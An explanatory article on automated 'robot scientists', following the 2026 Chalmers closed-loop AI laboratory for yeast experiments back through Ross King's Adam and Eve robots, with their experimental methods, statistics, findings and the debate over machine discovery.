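# The Chalmers AI scientist and its experiments on brewer's yeast

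## What an automated yeast experiment tests

On 30 September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden, announced an AI scientist that forms hypotheses about brewer's yeast, has laboratory robots test them and uses the results to choose another experiment. Wik (2026) calls it a "closed-loop AI laboratory" in the university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*. The study, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* by Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), appeared in the Journal of the Royal Society Interface. Its senior author, Ross King, is a computer scientist who has built such machines for more than two decades.

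The Chalmers system consists of software, databases of yeast biology and a set of laboratory robots. In its experiments, the robots grow yeast in small wells, add a chemical that slows growth, add a nutrient to some of the wells, and measure what difference the nutrient makes.

### Yeast and what remains unknown about it

*Saccharomyces cerevisiae* is a single-celled fungus known as both brewer's yeast and baker's yeast. The university's announcement uses the name "brewer's yeast", and the scientific paper uses "baker's yeast". Like animals and plants, and unlike bacteria, the yeast is a eukaryote, an organism whose cells have a nucleus. Biologists treat it as a model organism, a species they study closely to learn about others.

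Researchers use yeast largely for practical reasons. It is cheap to grow, doubles in under two hours and tolerates the removal of single genes, and about a third of its genes have obvious human counterparts, according to *Did the early full genome sequencing of yeast boost gene function discovery?* (2023). *From beer to breadboards* (2024) describes how geneticists have replaced yeast genes one at a time with the human versions to find out which still work. Yeast also suits automated research because researchers have spent decades entering their findings in shared databases with fixed vocabularies, which a program can search directly.

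In 1996 yeast became the first eukaryote with a fully sequenced genome. It has about 6,000 genes, most of which carry the instructions for one protein each. The sequence lists the genes but doesn't show what many of them do. *Hidden in plain sight* (Wood, Lock and colleagues, 2019) counted a protein as known if curators could link it to at least one of 117 biological processes, such as DNA replication. Even by this loose standard, 978 yeast proteins were unknown. The known share was 82%, up from 77% a decade before. Progress has also been slow in fission yeast, a distant relative. Wood and colleagues found 676 fission yeast proteins of unknown role in 2018, and *PomBase in 2026* reports 616 for December 2025.

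### Removing genes and adding chemicals

A biologist can find out what a gene does by removing it and seeing what goes wrong. A yeast strain that lacks one known gene but is otherwise normal is called a deletion strain, and laboratories keep collections with a separate strain for most of the genes in the genome. *Automating Hypothesis Generation and Testing* (Brunnsåker, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the Chalmers study, compares the method to working out how a car runs by taking out one part at a time. The car won't start without its battery, is only louder without its muffler, and might seem fine without its radiator until the first hot day.

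A gene's effect also depends on other genes. Yeast that lacks the gene GAL3 grows very poorly on the sugar galactose. Yeast that lacks GAL80 grows on it more or less normally, and so does yeast that lacks both genes. An experimenter who removed only GAL3 would wrongly conclude that yeast always needs it to grow well on galactose. With 6,000 genes there are about 18 million pairs to test, which is one of Brunnsåker's arguments for automating the work.

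The Chalmers software formed its hypotheses partly from measurements of thousands of deletion strains, which Mülleder, Calvani and colleagues (2016) reported in *Functional Metabolomics Describes the Yeast Biosynthetic Regulome*. The robots then grew only one strain, a reference strain that lacks the gene HO. That gene matters only for mating type, so the strain can stand in for normal yeast.

Mülleder and colleagues had measured amino acids, which are metabolites, the small molecules that a cell makes, uses or breaks down. Cells build proteins from twenty amino acids, including arginine, glutamate, lysine and proline, which recur in the Chalmers experiments. A metabolite's accumulation is its level inside the cell. Brunnsåker and colleagues grew their yeast in a liquid with sugar and a nitrogen salt but no amino acids, so the cells had to make their own unless the robots supplied some. They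 then analyzed the contents of the cells using metabolomics, the measurement of many metabolites in a sample at once. They did this with a mass spectrometer, which separates charged molecules by the ratio of their mass to their charge.

The effects of most yeast genes don't show when the yeast is warm and well fed. Wood and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 34% of deletion strains grew abnormally under standard laboratory conditions, although 97% of genes were needed for the best growth in at least one of the conditions tried. The Chalmers experiments therefore use stressors, which are chemicals or conditions that slow yeast growth. These include caffeine, formic acid, lithium chloride and a very strong sugar solution. Resistance is how well the yeast grows despite the stressor. The supplement is the compound, usually an amino acid, that the robots add to the growth medium to test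 a hypothesis.

*Knowledge models and inference frameworks for scientific discovery* (Gower, 2026), a thesis by another of the study's authors, narrows one hypothesis in steps until a robot can test it. The first version is the general claim that yeast grows differently in some conditions than in others. The second links growth under an added chemical to the level of amino acids in the cell. In the third, the chemical is caffeine and the amino acid is arginine, and yeast exposed to caffeine is predicted to grow less if the arginine level inside the cell is high than if it is normal. The robots at Chalmers cannot set the arginine level inside a cell and can only add arginine to the liquid around it. The final version therefore predicts less growth over 20 hours in caffeine plus arginine than in caffeine alone, with each compound at 5 millimolar (mM, thousandths of a mole per litre).

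That last step changes the claim. As Gower points out, the final version can substitute for the third only if arginine in the liquid also raises arginine in the cell, which needs a separate check. The experiment therefore tests whether the supplement accumulates in the cells and whether growth changes, and either can be true without the other. If growth drops but the arginine inside the cells does not change, the supplement has had an effect, but the proposed explanation for it is in doubt.

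### From cloudy wells to a single number

An instrument estimates how much yeast is in each well, without counting cells, by shining light through the well and recording how much is blocked. Yeast cells scatter light, so a well with more cells gives a higher reading, called the optical density. Repeated readings plotted against time make a growth curve, which typically starts flat, climbs steeply while the cells double, and levels off as the food runs low.

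In *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists*, Bjurström, Gower and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, measured the growth of a strain lacking YGR067C, a gene of unknown function, and of a reference strain every 20 minutes. The deletion strain grew better, at least in that medium and over 24 hours. It reached an optical density of 0.338 after 24 hours, compared with 0.265 for the reference strain, and its maximum growth rate was 0.450 per hour, compared with 0.402. The group did not rebuild the deletion strain independently and regards the link between the missing gene and the better growth as provisional.

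Bjurström and colleagues compared two features of each curve. The Chalmers system uses one, the area under the growth curve, or AUC. Suppose that the readings for two wells, invented here for the purpose, are these:

| Hours | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical density without stressor | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Optical density with stressor | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

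The area is the sum of four results, each the average of two neighbouring readings multiplied by the five hours between them. The first well has an AUC of 10 and the second an AUC of 5. The second well's final reading is only 40% lower than the first's, but its AUC is half as large because the AUC also reflects its late start. A culture that starts late and then catches up can have the same AUC as one that starts promptly and stalls at a low level, so the AUC measures the amount of growth over the 20 hours but not how the growth went wrong.

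### Interaction effects and negative controls

Now add a supplement. Its effect on unstressed yeast may differ from its effect on stressed yeast, so the experiment needs four kinds of well. With more invented numbers, the AUCs might be:

| | No stressor | Stressor |
|---|---|---|
| No supplement | 10 | 5 |
| Supplement | 10 | 2.5 |

The stressor alone halves growth, and the supplement alone leaves it unchanged. If each had the same effect in combination as it does separately, growth in the wells with both would be 5. It is 2.5, a quarter of normal growth. This additional 50% reduction is the interaction effect. Biologists would call it synergistic because the combination is worse than expected from the separate effects. Had growth in the wells with both reached 7, the supplement would have partly rescued the yeast from the stressor.

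The calculation keeps two separate harms from being mistaken for an interaction. Suppose instead that the supplement is mildly harmful and lowers the AUC of unstressed yeast from 10 to 8, and that the wells with both stressor and supplement reach 4. That is the lowest of the four figures, but it is half of 8, so the stressor has halved the AUC just as it did without the supplement, and there is no interaction. Under the final wording of Gower's caffeine hypothesis, this case would count as a success because 4 is less than 5. It would fail the stricter test for an interaction effect, which Brunnsåker and colleagues ran.

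The arithmetic above multiplies proportions, but one could instead subtract amounts. In the last example, subtraction would give an expected value of 10 − 5 − 2 = 3, and the observed 4 would then suggest slight protection. Brunnsåker and colleagues fit their statistical model to the logarithm of the AUC, which turns multiplication into addition, so their interaction effects are also proportional.

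An interaction effect does not by itself show that the particular supplement matters. Yeast can feed on amino acids, and perhaps any of them would have shifted growth under the stressor. To check this, the robots add a different compound in place of the supplement in some wells, as a negative control. In the caffeine experiment, the supplement was arginine and the negative control was alanine, another amino acid. The software picks the control from the amino acids for which its own analysis found no link to the trait in question. In the first invented example, a control that left stressed yeast at 5 would indicate that the effect is specific to the supplement, while one that brought it down to 2.5 would indicate that it is not. Real results are seldom this clear. Some controls have the same kind of effect as the supplement but a smaller one, which makes specificity a matter of degree.

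### The research cycle and the closed loop

Gower draws scientific research as a cycle of eight steps, with separate places for matters such as simulation and measurement. Five are enough to follow the Chalmers system:

1. Hypothesis: a statement that could turn out to be false, such as the one about arginine and caffeine. Rule learning and regression, a statistical method, produced 1,933 of these.
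2. Design: a plan for what to add to the wells and in what amounts. Large language models drew up the plans.
3. Experiment: robots fill the wells, grow the yeast and take samples from it.
4. Analysis: software turns the readings into AUCs, estimates the interaction effect and compares the level of the supplement inside the cells with and without the addition.
5. Revision: the results count for or against the hypothesis, and may suggest another.

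The loop is closed if, at the fifth step, the results of one experiment determine the next. A robot that works through a fixed list of a thousand experiments overnight is automated, but its loop is open, because the last experiment would be the same whatever the first one showed. In *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research*, King, Liakata and colleagues (2011) defined a robot scientist as a machine that originates hypotheses, devises and physically runs experiments to test them, interprets the results "and then repeat[s] the cycle". King's Adam and Eve were earlier attempts at such a machine. Gower compares the arrangement to active learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses which example to learn from next. Choosing well matters when each experiment takes most of a day and there are far more candidates than anyone could test.

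A closed loop can still need people. At Chalmers, people prepared stock solutions, carried some plates between machines and checked each plan for safety before the robots began. The term also doesn't imply a particular number of cycles. Brunnsåker and colleagues examined nine hypotheses, one of which came from the results of an earlier experiment.

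## Adam, the first robot scientist, 1999 to 2009

In AIhub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026), Ross King recalls that he had the idea of automating a whole research cycle in the late 1990s, when he took his first academic post at the University of Wales, Aberystwyth. King, Young and colleagues gave two motives in *The Robot Scientist Project* (2005). They believed that fully understanding a phenomenon requires being able to build a machine that reproduces it, and they included science among such phenomena. They also saw laboratories producing data faster than people could analyze it.

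Programs that form scientific hypotheses were about thirty years old by then. DENDRAL, begun at Stanford in the 1960s, worked out the structure of chemical compounds from their mass spectra. The biochemist Joshua Lederberg wanted a system that could identify compounds on Mars without waiting for radio signals from Earth, but as Gower recounts, DENDRAL never flew on the Viking missions. BACON, a program of the late 1970s, searched for laws in tables of measurements and rediscovered versions of Kepler's third law and the ideal gas law.

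King pointed out in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists* that most of these programs could not physically run their own experiments. This matters when two explanations fit the available data equally well, because more analysis won't show which is right and someone has to collect new data that can. Bruce Buchanan, who had worked on DENDRAL, told The Scientist that King's robot was impressive but that King was not the first to dream of "intelligent assistants" in the laboratory.

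### Guessing which gene is missing

King's group described its first robot scientist in Nature in 2004. The machine consisted of a liquid-handling robot, a plate reader and three computers. It was tested on the chain of reactions that yeast uses to make the amino acids phenylalanine, tyrosine and tryptophan. Each reaction depends on an enzyme, a protein that speeds it up, and each enzyme depends on at least one gene. Biologists already knew which gene belonged to which enzyme. The group gave the program the reactions but withheld these matches, which the machine had to rediscover.

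The program represented the reactions as a logical model written in Prolog, a programming language in which programs consist of facts and rules. The model was a network of about ten reactions, with metabolites as points and enzymes as arrows between them. It predicted that a yeast strain would grow if and only if paths led from the nutrients in the medium to all three amino acids.

*Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) gives the example of a strain that lacks the gene YPR060C. The strain does not grow on a medium that supports normal yeast. Adding the metabolite chorismate does not restore growth, but adding prephenate, the next metabolite in the chain, does. The break must therefore lie between the two, and the missing gene probably encodes the enzyme that turns chorismate into prephenate. Adding phenylpyruvate, which lies further along, does not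 restore growth because the chain forks after prephenate and phenylpyruvate leads only to phenylalanine, so the cell still has no tyrosine.

Reasoning of this kind, from an observation to something that would explain it, is abduction. King and colleagues contrast it with deduction, using the rule that a cell that grows can make tryptophan. If a cell cannot make tryptophan, it follows by deduction that the cell cannot grow. If a cell does not grow, one may guess by abduction that it cannot make tryptophan. The guess isn't logically valid, because the cell might lack tyrosine instead, or the well might be contaminated. (Contamination was a real problem. The group put the noise in the robot's growth readings at about 25%.)

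Each of the robot's hypotheses was that a particular gene encodes the enzyme for a particular reaction. For each hypothesis, the program used the model to deduce whether the deletion strain would grow on a given medium. If the robot's results contradicted this prediction, they counted as evidence against the hypothesis.

### What the next experiment is worth

The robot had eight deletion strains and nine metabolites. With at most two metabolites in each well, 360 experiments were possible, and Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* estimates that running them all would have taken more than 180 days. The metabolites' prices also varied widely, with anthranilate at 10 on a relative scale, tryptophan at 53 and phosphoenolpyruvate at 9,375.

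An ideal program would find the series of experiments with the lowest expected cost that eliminates every hypothesis but one. That calculation becomes unmanageable as the number of hypotheses grows, so the group used an approximation:

expected cost = C + p × m × J₁ + (1 − p) × m × J₂

Here C is the price of the experiment under consideration, and m is the average price of the remaining experiments. The probability that the yeast will grow, p, is the combined probability of all the hypotheses that predict growth. J₁ estimates how many more experiments the robot will need if the yeast grows, and J₂ estimates how many it will need if the yeast does not. Both estimates come from information theory, where a hypothesis with probability 1/4 takes two yes-or-no results to single out and one with probability 1/8 takes three.

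Suppose, with invented probabilities, that four hypotheses are equally likely and that the remaining experiments cost 100 each on average. An experiment with anthranilate costs 10, and only one of the four hypotheses predicts growth. If the yeast grows, the search is over. If it doesn't, which has a probability of 0.75, three hypotheses remain and the formula allows for two more experiments. The expected cost is 10 + 0.75 × 100 × 2 = 160. An experiment with tryptophan costs 53, but two hypotheses predict growth and two do not, so one more experiment is enough either way and the expected cost is 53 + 100 = 153. The program would choose tryptophan, although that experiment costs about five times as much.

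King's group compared this method with always running the cheapest remaining experiment and with choosing experiments at random. Their method cost about a third as much as the first and about a hundredth as much as the second. Much of the difference from random choice comes from the price of phosphoenolpyruvate, which is in nine of the 45 possible media, so a random choice has a one in five chance of including it. The group also gave the task to nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. The best of them needed about as many rounds of experiments as the robot to reach a given accuracy.

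The evidence that the method saves money over cheapest-first is weaker than the evidence that it is faster. In an earlier test by Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues, their method reached 80% accuracy in 4 days, compared with 6 for random choice and 10 for cheapest-first, but cheapest-first cost less in total (*Combining inductive logic programming, active learning and robotics*, 2001).

Choosing experiments well could not make up for missing chemicals either. Aberystwyth University lists a single enzyme as the solution for only three of the eight strains. For most of the others, the robot had no metabolite to distinguish the remaining candidates.

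People still moved the plates in and out of the incubators, and a technician carried out certain other steps when prompted by the robot's software. King told AIhub that the whole cycle "wasn't fully automated" in 2004 and that the system did no novel science. The problem was also small, since the pathway had 17 genes according to *Active learning of digenic functions with boolean matrix logic programming* (2024).

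### Enzymes without genes

The group commissioned a second machine, Adam, at the end of 2005, according to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*. King has said that the name refers partly to Adam Smith, because the group wanted to change the economics of science. The hardware, which the group priced at £450,000, included a freezer of yeast strains, three liquid handlers, three incubators, three robot arms and two plate readers. Adam could start more than a thousand experiments a day. It recorded full growth curves, whereas the first robot had recorded only whether the yeast grew.

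To demonstrate that a machine could run one cycle after another, the group had Adam repeat the 2004 task, which had known answers, with the whole cycle automated. The results were slightly better than the original ones, according to the *Supporting Online Material* for the paper on Adam, published in *Science* in April 2009.

To discover something new, the group studied orphan enzymes. Biologists think these enzymes exist in yeast because they think the reactions they catalyze occur there, but they don't know which genes encode them. Adam's logical model covered most of what was known about yeast metabolism, with about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites. Abduction by pure logic was too slow for a model of that size, so the group replaced it with a method based on comparing genes.

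The software first listed the reactions in the model that had no gene and worked out which of them the cell needed for growth. It then looked up genes that encode the same class of enzyme in other organisms, searched the yeast genome for similar sequences, and proposed that the matching yeast genes encode the orphan enzyme. This is still abduction, because the similarity would be explained if the genes in both species had inherited their function from a common ancestor. Biologists annotate newly sequenced genomes in much the same way, as the group noted.

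The experiments had the same layout as the later ones at Chalmers, with a missing gene in place of the stressor. Adam grew normal yeast and the deletion strain, each with and without an added metabolite, in 24 wells per combination. The software chose metabolites that were within two reactions of the orphan enzyme and that Adam had in stock, a much simpler rule than the cost formula. If the hypothesis was right, the metabolite should affect the deletion strain's growth differently from that of normal yeast. The software built decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and measured how accurately they could tell the two strains' responses apart. It then estimated how often the trees would do as well with the wells' labels shuffled.

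Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and took 6,657,024 optical density readings. For 18 of the hypotheses, the probability of getting such a result with shuffled labels was below 5%. The group then searched the literature and found good evidence for six of the 20. Those enzymes had looked like orphans only because Adam's database was incomplete. The group treated the six as a test of the method, and five of them had passed the 5% threshold. Of the other 14 hypotheses, one was probably wrong and one had missed the threshold. The group reported the remaining 12 as new findings. King later wrote in Scientific American that Adam "experimentally confirmed 20 hypotheses", which overstates the number by at least two.

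The hypothesis that was probably wrong was that the gene BCY1 encodes a glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. Its experimental results were among the strongest. All 11 metabolites that Adam tested affected the deletion strain as predicted, and the decision trees reached 92% accuracy, the second-highest figure for the 20 hypotheses. But other biologists had good evidence that BCY1 helps to control a protein kinase, an enzyme that regulates other enzymes, and the loss of that control may be enough to explain the strain's unusual growth. Adam's model did not include regulation, so the software could not have proposed this explanation.

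The case shows a weakness in the whole method. A difference in growth is evidence that a gene is involved in a part of metabolism, but the gene may encode something other than the enzyme in question. Shuffling the labels guards against chance results but not against this error. A direct test requires the protein itself, and the group tested only one of the 13 enzymes this way. Ten of the 12 new findings rested only on growth curves and sequence similarity.

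### Three genes for one step in making lysine

The group directly tested the enzyme 2-aminoadipate:2-oxoglutarate aminotransferase. An aminotransferase moves an amino group, the nitrogen-containing part of an amino acid, from one molecule to another. This one moves it from glutamate to 2-oxoadipate, producing 2-aminoadipate, a metabolite on the way to lysine. (Aminoadipate is also the supplement in the Chalmers system's follow-up experiment.) Biologists had studied the enzyme since the 1950s, partly because of its role in antibiotic production and partly because animals do not make lysine this way, so a drug that blocked the enzyme might kill a fungus without harming the patient. In the 1960s they found that yeast has at least two forms of the enzyme, but it remained unclear which genes encoded them.

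Adam's database had one gene for the enzyme, Aadat, from the brown rat. A search of the yeast genome returned three similar genes, and the software formed a hypothesis for each. Three suitable metabolites were in stock: lysine, 2-aminoadipate and saccharopine, which lies between the other two in the pathway. The growth experiments gave these results:

| Gene | Similarity to the rat gene | Best accuracy in telling the strains apart | Probability with shuffled labels |
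|---|---|---|---|
| YER152C | Highest | 74% | 0.0332 |
| YJL060W (BNA3) | Second | 73% | 0.0084 |
| YGL202W (ARO8) | Third | 80% | Below 0.0001 |

All three passed, although the evidence was strongest for the gene least like the rat's and weakest for the one most like it.

The researchers then purified the three proteins by hand and ran the reaction backwards. They supplied 2-aminoadipate and 2-oxoglutarate, which the enzyme should convert into glutamate. They also added a second enzyme that consumes glutamate and produces a compound that absorbs ultraviolet light, so a rise in absorbance meant that the protein was working. All three proteins passed this test too.

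The group also built strains that lacked two of the genes. Yeast without YGL202W and YJL060W died. Yeast without YGL202W and YER152C responded more strongly to the added metabolites than yeast lacking only one of them, which is expected if each gene can partly compensate for the loss of the other. The third pair was less informative, because yeast without YJL060W and YER152C behaved much like yeast without YJL060W only. The *Supporting Online Material* therefore concludes that YGL202W and YJL060W encode the enzyme and that YER152C "probably" does.

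KEGG, a public database of genes and reactions, already listed YGL202W for this enzyme, probably because of a 1998 experiment. Strictly speaking, the enzyme was therefore not an orphan, and Adam's new contribution was the other two genes. Biologists do not seem to have settled since then which genes encode the enzyme. *Evolutionary origin and functional diversification of aminotransferases* lists ARO8 and ARO9 as yeast enzymes that act on aminoadipate, but ARO9 was not among Adam's candidates. Another review, *Interconnected Set of Enzymes Provide Lysine Biosynthetic Intermediates and Ornithine Derivatives*, calls the enzyme "poorly known" and counts two in yeast, while Adam's results suggest three.

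### The dispute over the word "scientist"

The group's paper described Adam's findings as modest but not trivial. It also addressed an objection that goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's planned computer could originate nothing and do only what people knew how to order it to do. On this view, Adam's discoveries were already implicit in the model and database that people had given it. King answered in Scientific American, using an analogy from Alan Turing, that programmers should not get all the credit for what their machines do, just as teachers do not get all the credit for what their pupils discover.

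The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad told Whittock (2009), in *Should we make way for the robots and leave the lab?*, that machines "don't discover": "People discover, and people design machines to help them discover." Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence, accepted that Adam was an autonomous laboratory but was cautious about the term "robot scientist". In *Adam and Eve, Can a Robot Replace a Scientist?* (Journal of Young Investigators, 2017), Duc Pham, an engineer at Cardiff University, thought that such robots were "more like junior lab assistant(s)". King conceded in the same article that the money spent on Adam would probably have gone further if spent on human biologists.

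King also conceded that Adam's autonomy was limited. Its hardware and software often broke down and needed a technician, so nobody could start it and come back weeks later to read the conclusions. He maintained, though, that forming and confirming the hypotheses took no human effort, intellectual or physical. That claim is defensible for the steps from the finished model to the statistical verdict, but it leaves out a good deal of human work before and after them. According to a University of Cambridge announcement, two biologists, Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir, helped to build the logical model and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the media and growth conditions. People also chose orphan enzymes as the problem, and people, not Adam, noticed that BCY1 had another explanation and that six of the enzymes were not orphans.

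The most sweeping criticism came from the physicists Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate, and Elihu Abrahams, in a letter to Science in June 2009. They wrote that King's group was "seriously mistaken about the nature of the scientific enterprise". They used the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's distinction between normal science, which solves problems within an accepted framework, and revolutionary science, which replaces the framework. They argued that a machine might do normal science, but that it adds little to knowledge, and that no mechanism exists by which a machine could do revolutionary science.

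In *Make way for robot scientists*, King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) replied that normal science makes up the vast bulk of science and can hardly be unimportant. They agreed that nobody could automate revolutionary science at the time, but argued that critics' failure to imagine a mechanism did not rule one out. As a precedent they offered chess, in which computers had improved gradually from weak play to world championship level. They saw a similar continuum in science, from Adam through most human scientists to Darwin and Newton. The analogy assumes that scientific ability lies on a single scale, which is much of what Anderson and Abrahams denied. Adam could not settle that question, because its software searched for one kind of fact within a framework that people had supplied.

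Two years after Adam's findings appeared, King wrote in Scientific American that no one had reported a mistake in them, but that, as far as he knew, no one outside his group had tried to reproduce them. By then his group was already working on Adam's successor, Eve.

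## Eve, from drug screening to yeast metabolism, 2009 to 2023

King's group commissioned Eve in early 2009 and installed it beside Adam in Aberystwyth. In January 2010, *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* described it as still under development. Wik notes that Eve's original purpose was drug discovery. Eve at first used yeast to take measurements for drug screening, whereas Adam had studied the biology of yeast itself. The same robot, now in Gothenburg, grew the yeast for the 2026 study.

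The search for a drug starts with an assay, a test that indicates whether a compound might treat a disease and is cheap enough to run thousands of times. A laboratory runs the assay on a collection of compounds, called a library, and the compounds that pass are called hits. Few compounds in any library work, so many hits are false, and the laboratory tests the hits again more carefully. From the confirmed hits, chemists derive a quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR), a formula that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure. They make new compounds that the formula predicts will be active, test them and refit the formula, until they have a compound good enough to develop further.

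Drug companies had used most of their robots to screen whole compound libraries. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues wanted a single machine that could screen, confirm hits and run the QSAR cycles (*Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, 2015). Eve could test more than 10,000 compounds a day but couldn't make new ones, so in the QSAR cycles it chose untested compounds from its library. The group concentrated on tropical diseases, partly because the task is clear (kill the parasite) and partly because the drug industry spends little on them.

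### Yeast with a parasite's enzyme

*Plasmodium vivax*, one of the parasites that cause malaria, is difficult to grow in a laboratory, so Williams and colleagues used yeast instead. They focused on an enzyme called DHFR, which the parasite, yeast and people all have. In one yeast strain they replaced the yeast's own DHFR gene with the parasite's. A second strain received the gene from a drug-resistant form of the parasite, and a third received the human gene. A useful compound should slow the growth of both strains with parasite enzymes but not the strain with the human enzyme. If it slows all three, it may simply be poisonous.

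The strains grew in the same well, each marked with a fluorescent protein of a different colour, and Eve measured the fluorescence every 90 minutes to see which was growing more slowly. This assay, unlike a test on a purified enzyme, requires the compound to enter a living cell and act there. The group acknowledged that it does not rule out harm to people, because a compound can damage human cells in ways unrelated to DHFR.

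The group built assays for three enzymes from the parasites that cause malaria, Chagas disease, African sleeping sickness, schistosomiasis and leishmaniasis, though not all three from each parasite. Each assay took about one person-month and $15,000 to engineer, which the group considered much faster and cheaper than usual. Eve then screened about 14,400 varied compounds and a second library of about 1,600 approved drugs, for which the group hoped to find new uses.

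The main hit was TNP-470, a compound that researchers had investigated as a cancer drug because it blocks the growth of blood vessels. In Eve's assays it was highly active against the *P. vivax* enzyme. In follow-up tests on purified enzymes, 0.16 micromolar (millionths of a mole per litre) halved the activity of the parasite's DHFR, while halving the activity of the human enzyme took more than 165 micromolar, about a thousand times as much.

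Other laboratories already knew that TNP-470 inhibits a related malaria parasite, *P. falciparum*, by blocking a different enzyme. The second target was new. Williams and colleagues argued that having two targets should slow the evolution of resistance, because a parasite would have to change both enzymes at once, but they did not test this. A hit at this stage would also need much more development to become a medicine.

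Eve found TNP-470 by ordinary screening, testing the compounds one after another. The group thought the library of approved drugs was too small for the method in which Eve chooses what to test. The result is good evidence that the engineered yeast works for drug screening, but it doesn't show whether Eve could choose its own experiments well.

### Which compound to test next

For the QSAR cycles, the software described each compound by a long list of yes-or-no features, each indicating whether the molecule contained a particular short chain of connected atoms. It then fitted a weight to each feature by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights. A compound's predicted activity was the sum of the weights of the features it had.

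This method also gives the uncertainty of each prediction, and the software used both numbers to choose which compounds to test. It favoured compounds with high predicted activity, but also those with uncertain predictions, because testing an unfamiliar kind of molecule improves the formula even when the molecule turns out to be useless.

Each of Adam's hypotheses could be written as a sentence, such as that a certain gene encodes a certain enzyme. Eve's hypotheses in this work were whole formulas, which can be tested by their predictions but don't explain why a compound works.

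In the physical trial, Eve started from results for 4,800 compounds and went through three rounds, with 96 newly chosen compounds in each. It tested every chosen compound at several concentrations, with eight replicates, and the results went into the formula for the next round. This was a short closed loop. People had defined the problem and engineered the yeast, and they had to start some of the programs by hand between steps.

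Three rounds were too few to show whether choosing compounds beats screening them all. Williams and colleagues therefore simulated thousands of cycles. They already had results for the entire library of 14,400 compounds, so they hid them from the software and revealed each one only when the software asked for it. They valued the outcome as

net benefit = cost of the compounds left untested − value of the hits missed − cost of the learning cycles

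Suppose testing a compound costs $1 (all prices here are invented). The software tests 4,800 compounds, then ten more rounds of 96, for a total of 5,760, or 40% of the library. Leaving the rest untested saves $8,640. If the software has missed five hits worth $1,000 each, and each round costs an extra $100, the net benefit is 8,640 − 5,000 − 1,000 = $2,640. But if each hit is worth $2,000, the same run loses $2,360 compared with testing the whole library.

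In the group's example for *P. vivax* DHFR, the best point to stop was after screening between a third and a half of the library. The method usually did better than a full screen across a wide range of prices, and the saving should grow with the size of the library. The comparison was rather generous to Eve because the alternative screened compounds in random order. Williams and colleagues expected that sorting the compounds by chemical diversity alone would find hits faster, but they did not try it. It is therefore unknown how much of the benefit came from learning and how much a well-ordered list would have captured.

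The group conceded that early discovery is cheap beside clinical trials, which limits how much the saving matters. They replied that trials fail because human biology is complicated, which nobody can fix soon, whereas laboratories could automate early discovery with existing machines. That is a sensible reason to automate early discovery first, but it doesn't increase the saving as a share of the total cost.

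### The diauxic shift

Eve's next subject was yeast itself, specifically how it responds when its sugar runs out. Yeast with plenty of glucose ferments it into ethanol, even when there is enough oxygen to burn the sugar completely. Once the glucose is gone, the cells switch to respiring that ethanol in their mitochondria, the compartments where cells use oxygen to release energy. This change, called the diauxic shift, appears on a growth curve as a fast climb followed by a slower one.

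The cell has to rebuild much of its chemistry to make the change. It turns up hundreds of genes at about this time, according to *Coordination of the dynamics of yeast sphingolipid metabolism during the diauxic shift*, and turns down others whose products it no longer needs in the same amounts. Zampar, Kümmel and colleagues (2013), in *Temporal system-level organization of the switch from glycolytic to gluconeogenic operation*, followed 69 metabolites and 72 enzymes through the shift and found that it starts before the glucose runs out, when the cells slow its breakdown and build up storage compounds. Once the glucose is gone, carbon flows through the same pathway in reverse.

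Biologists are interested in the shift partly because many cancer cells also ferment glucose when they could respire it, which is known as the Warburg effect. The shift also appealed to King's group because many genes control it and nobody has a good model of how they do so, which left a lot for a machine to correct.

### Three cycles of revision

Coutant, Roper and colleagues (2019), in *Closed-loop cycles of experiment design, execution, and learning*, built a computer model of the shift by connecting an existing model of yeast's metabolic reactions to a network of the genes that control them. In this network, each gene's activity depends on the activity of its regulators a moment earlier, with some randomness. *A comprehensive gene regulatory network for the diauxic shift in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* supplied the starting network, which researchers had assembled by hand from reviews, databases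 and the primary literature. Its links were mostly sound, but it lacked many others, and it predicted that almost any deletion strain would go through the shift.

In the first cycle, software added genes and links to the network using published measurements of gene activity. Eve then grew 192 deletion strains that were not used in the revision. The revised model, M1, predicted their growth significantly better than the original did.

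The second cycle compared two ways of choosing experiments. Software selected 80 deletion strains predicted to be informative, mainly by running the model in both directions. The model can be run forwards to predict how active each gene should be, or backwards from a measured growth curve to find the activity that would best explain that growth. If the two values differ widely, the model is probably wrong about that gene, so the gene is worth deleting. The group drew another 80 strains at random from those lacking a known regulatory gene. Eve grew both sets and tracked their glucose consumption. A revision program then used each set of results to make a separate version of M1, removing links whenever this brought the predicted growth closer to the measured growth.

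On 281 test strains, both new versions were significantly more accurate than M1. To decide between them, the group used the third cycle to run what philosophers of science call crucial experiments. Software picked the 81 deletion strains for which the two versions' predictions of growth after the shift differed most, and Eve grew them. The version based on chosen experiments, M1-smart, did significantly better than the version based on random ones.

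This supports the group's claim that a model learns more from chosen experiments than from random ones. The group drew the random set only from regulatory genes, which made the test harder to pass. Still, it compared only two sets of 80 strains, one chosen and one random, so luck in the random draw may account for part of the difference. Strains picked for maximum disagreement between the models also show which model is better, but not how much the two differ on an ordinary strain.

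M1-smart had 92 more genes (45%) and 1,048 more interactions (147%) than the original network. Coutant and colleagues count these as additions to knowledge about the shift. Eve's experiments checked the network, but the program that learned from their results in the second cycle only removed links. All of the growth must therefore have come from the first cycle, in which software analysed other laboratories' data.

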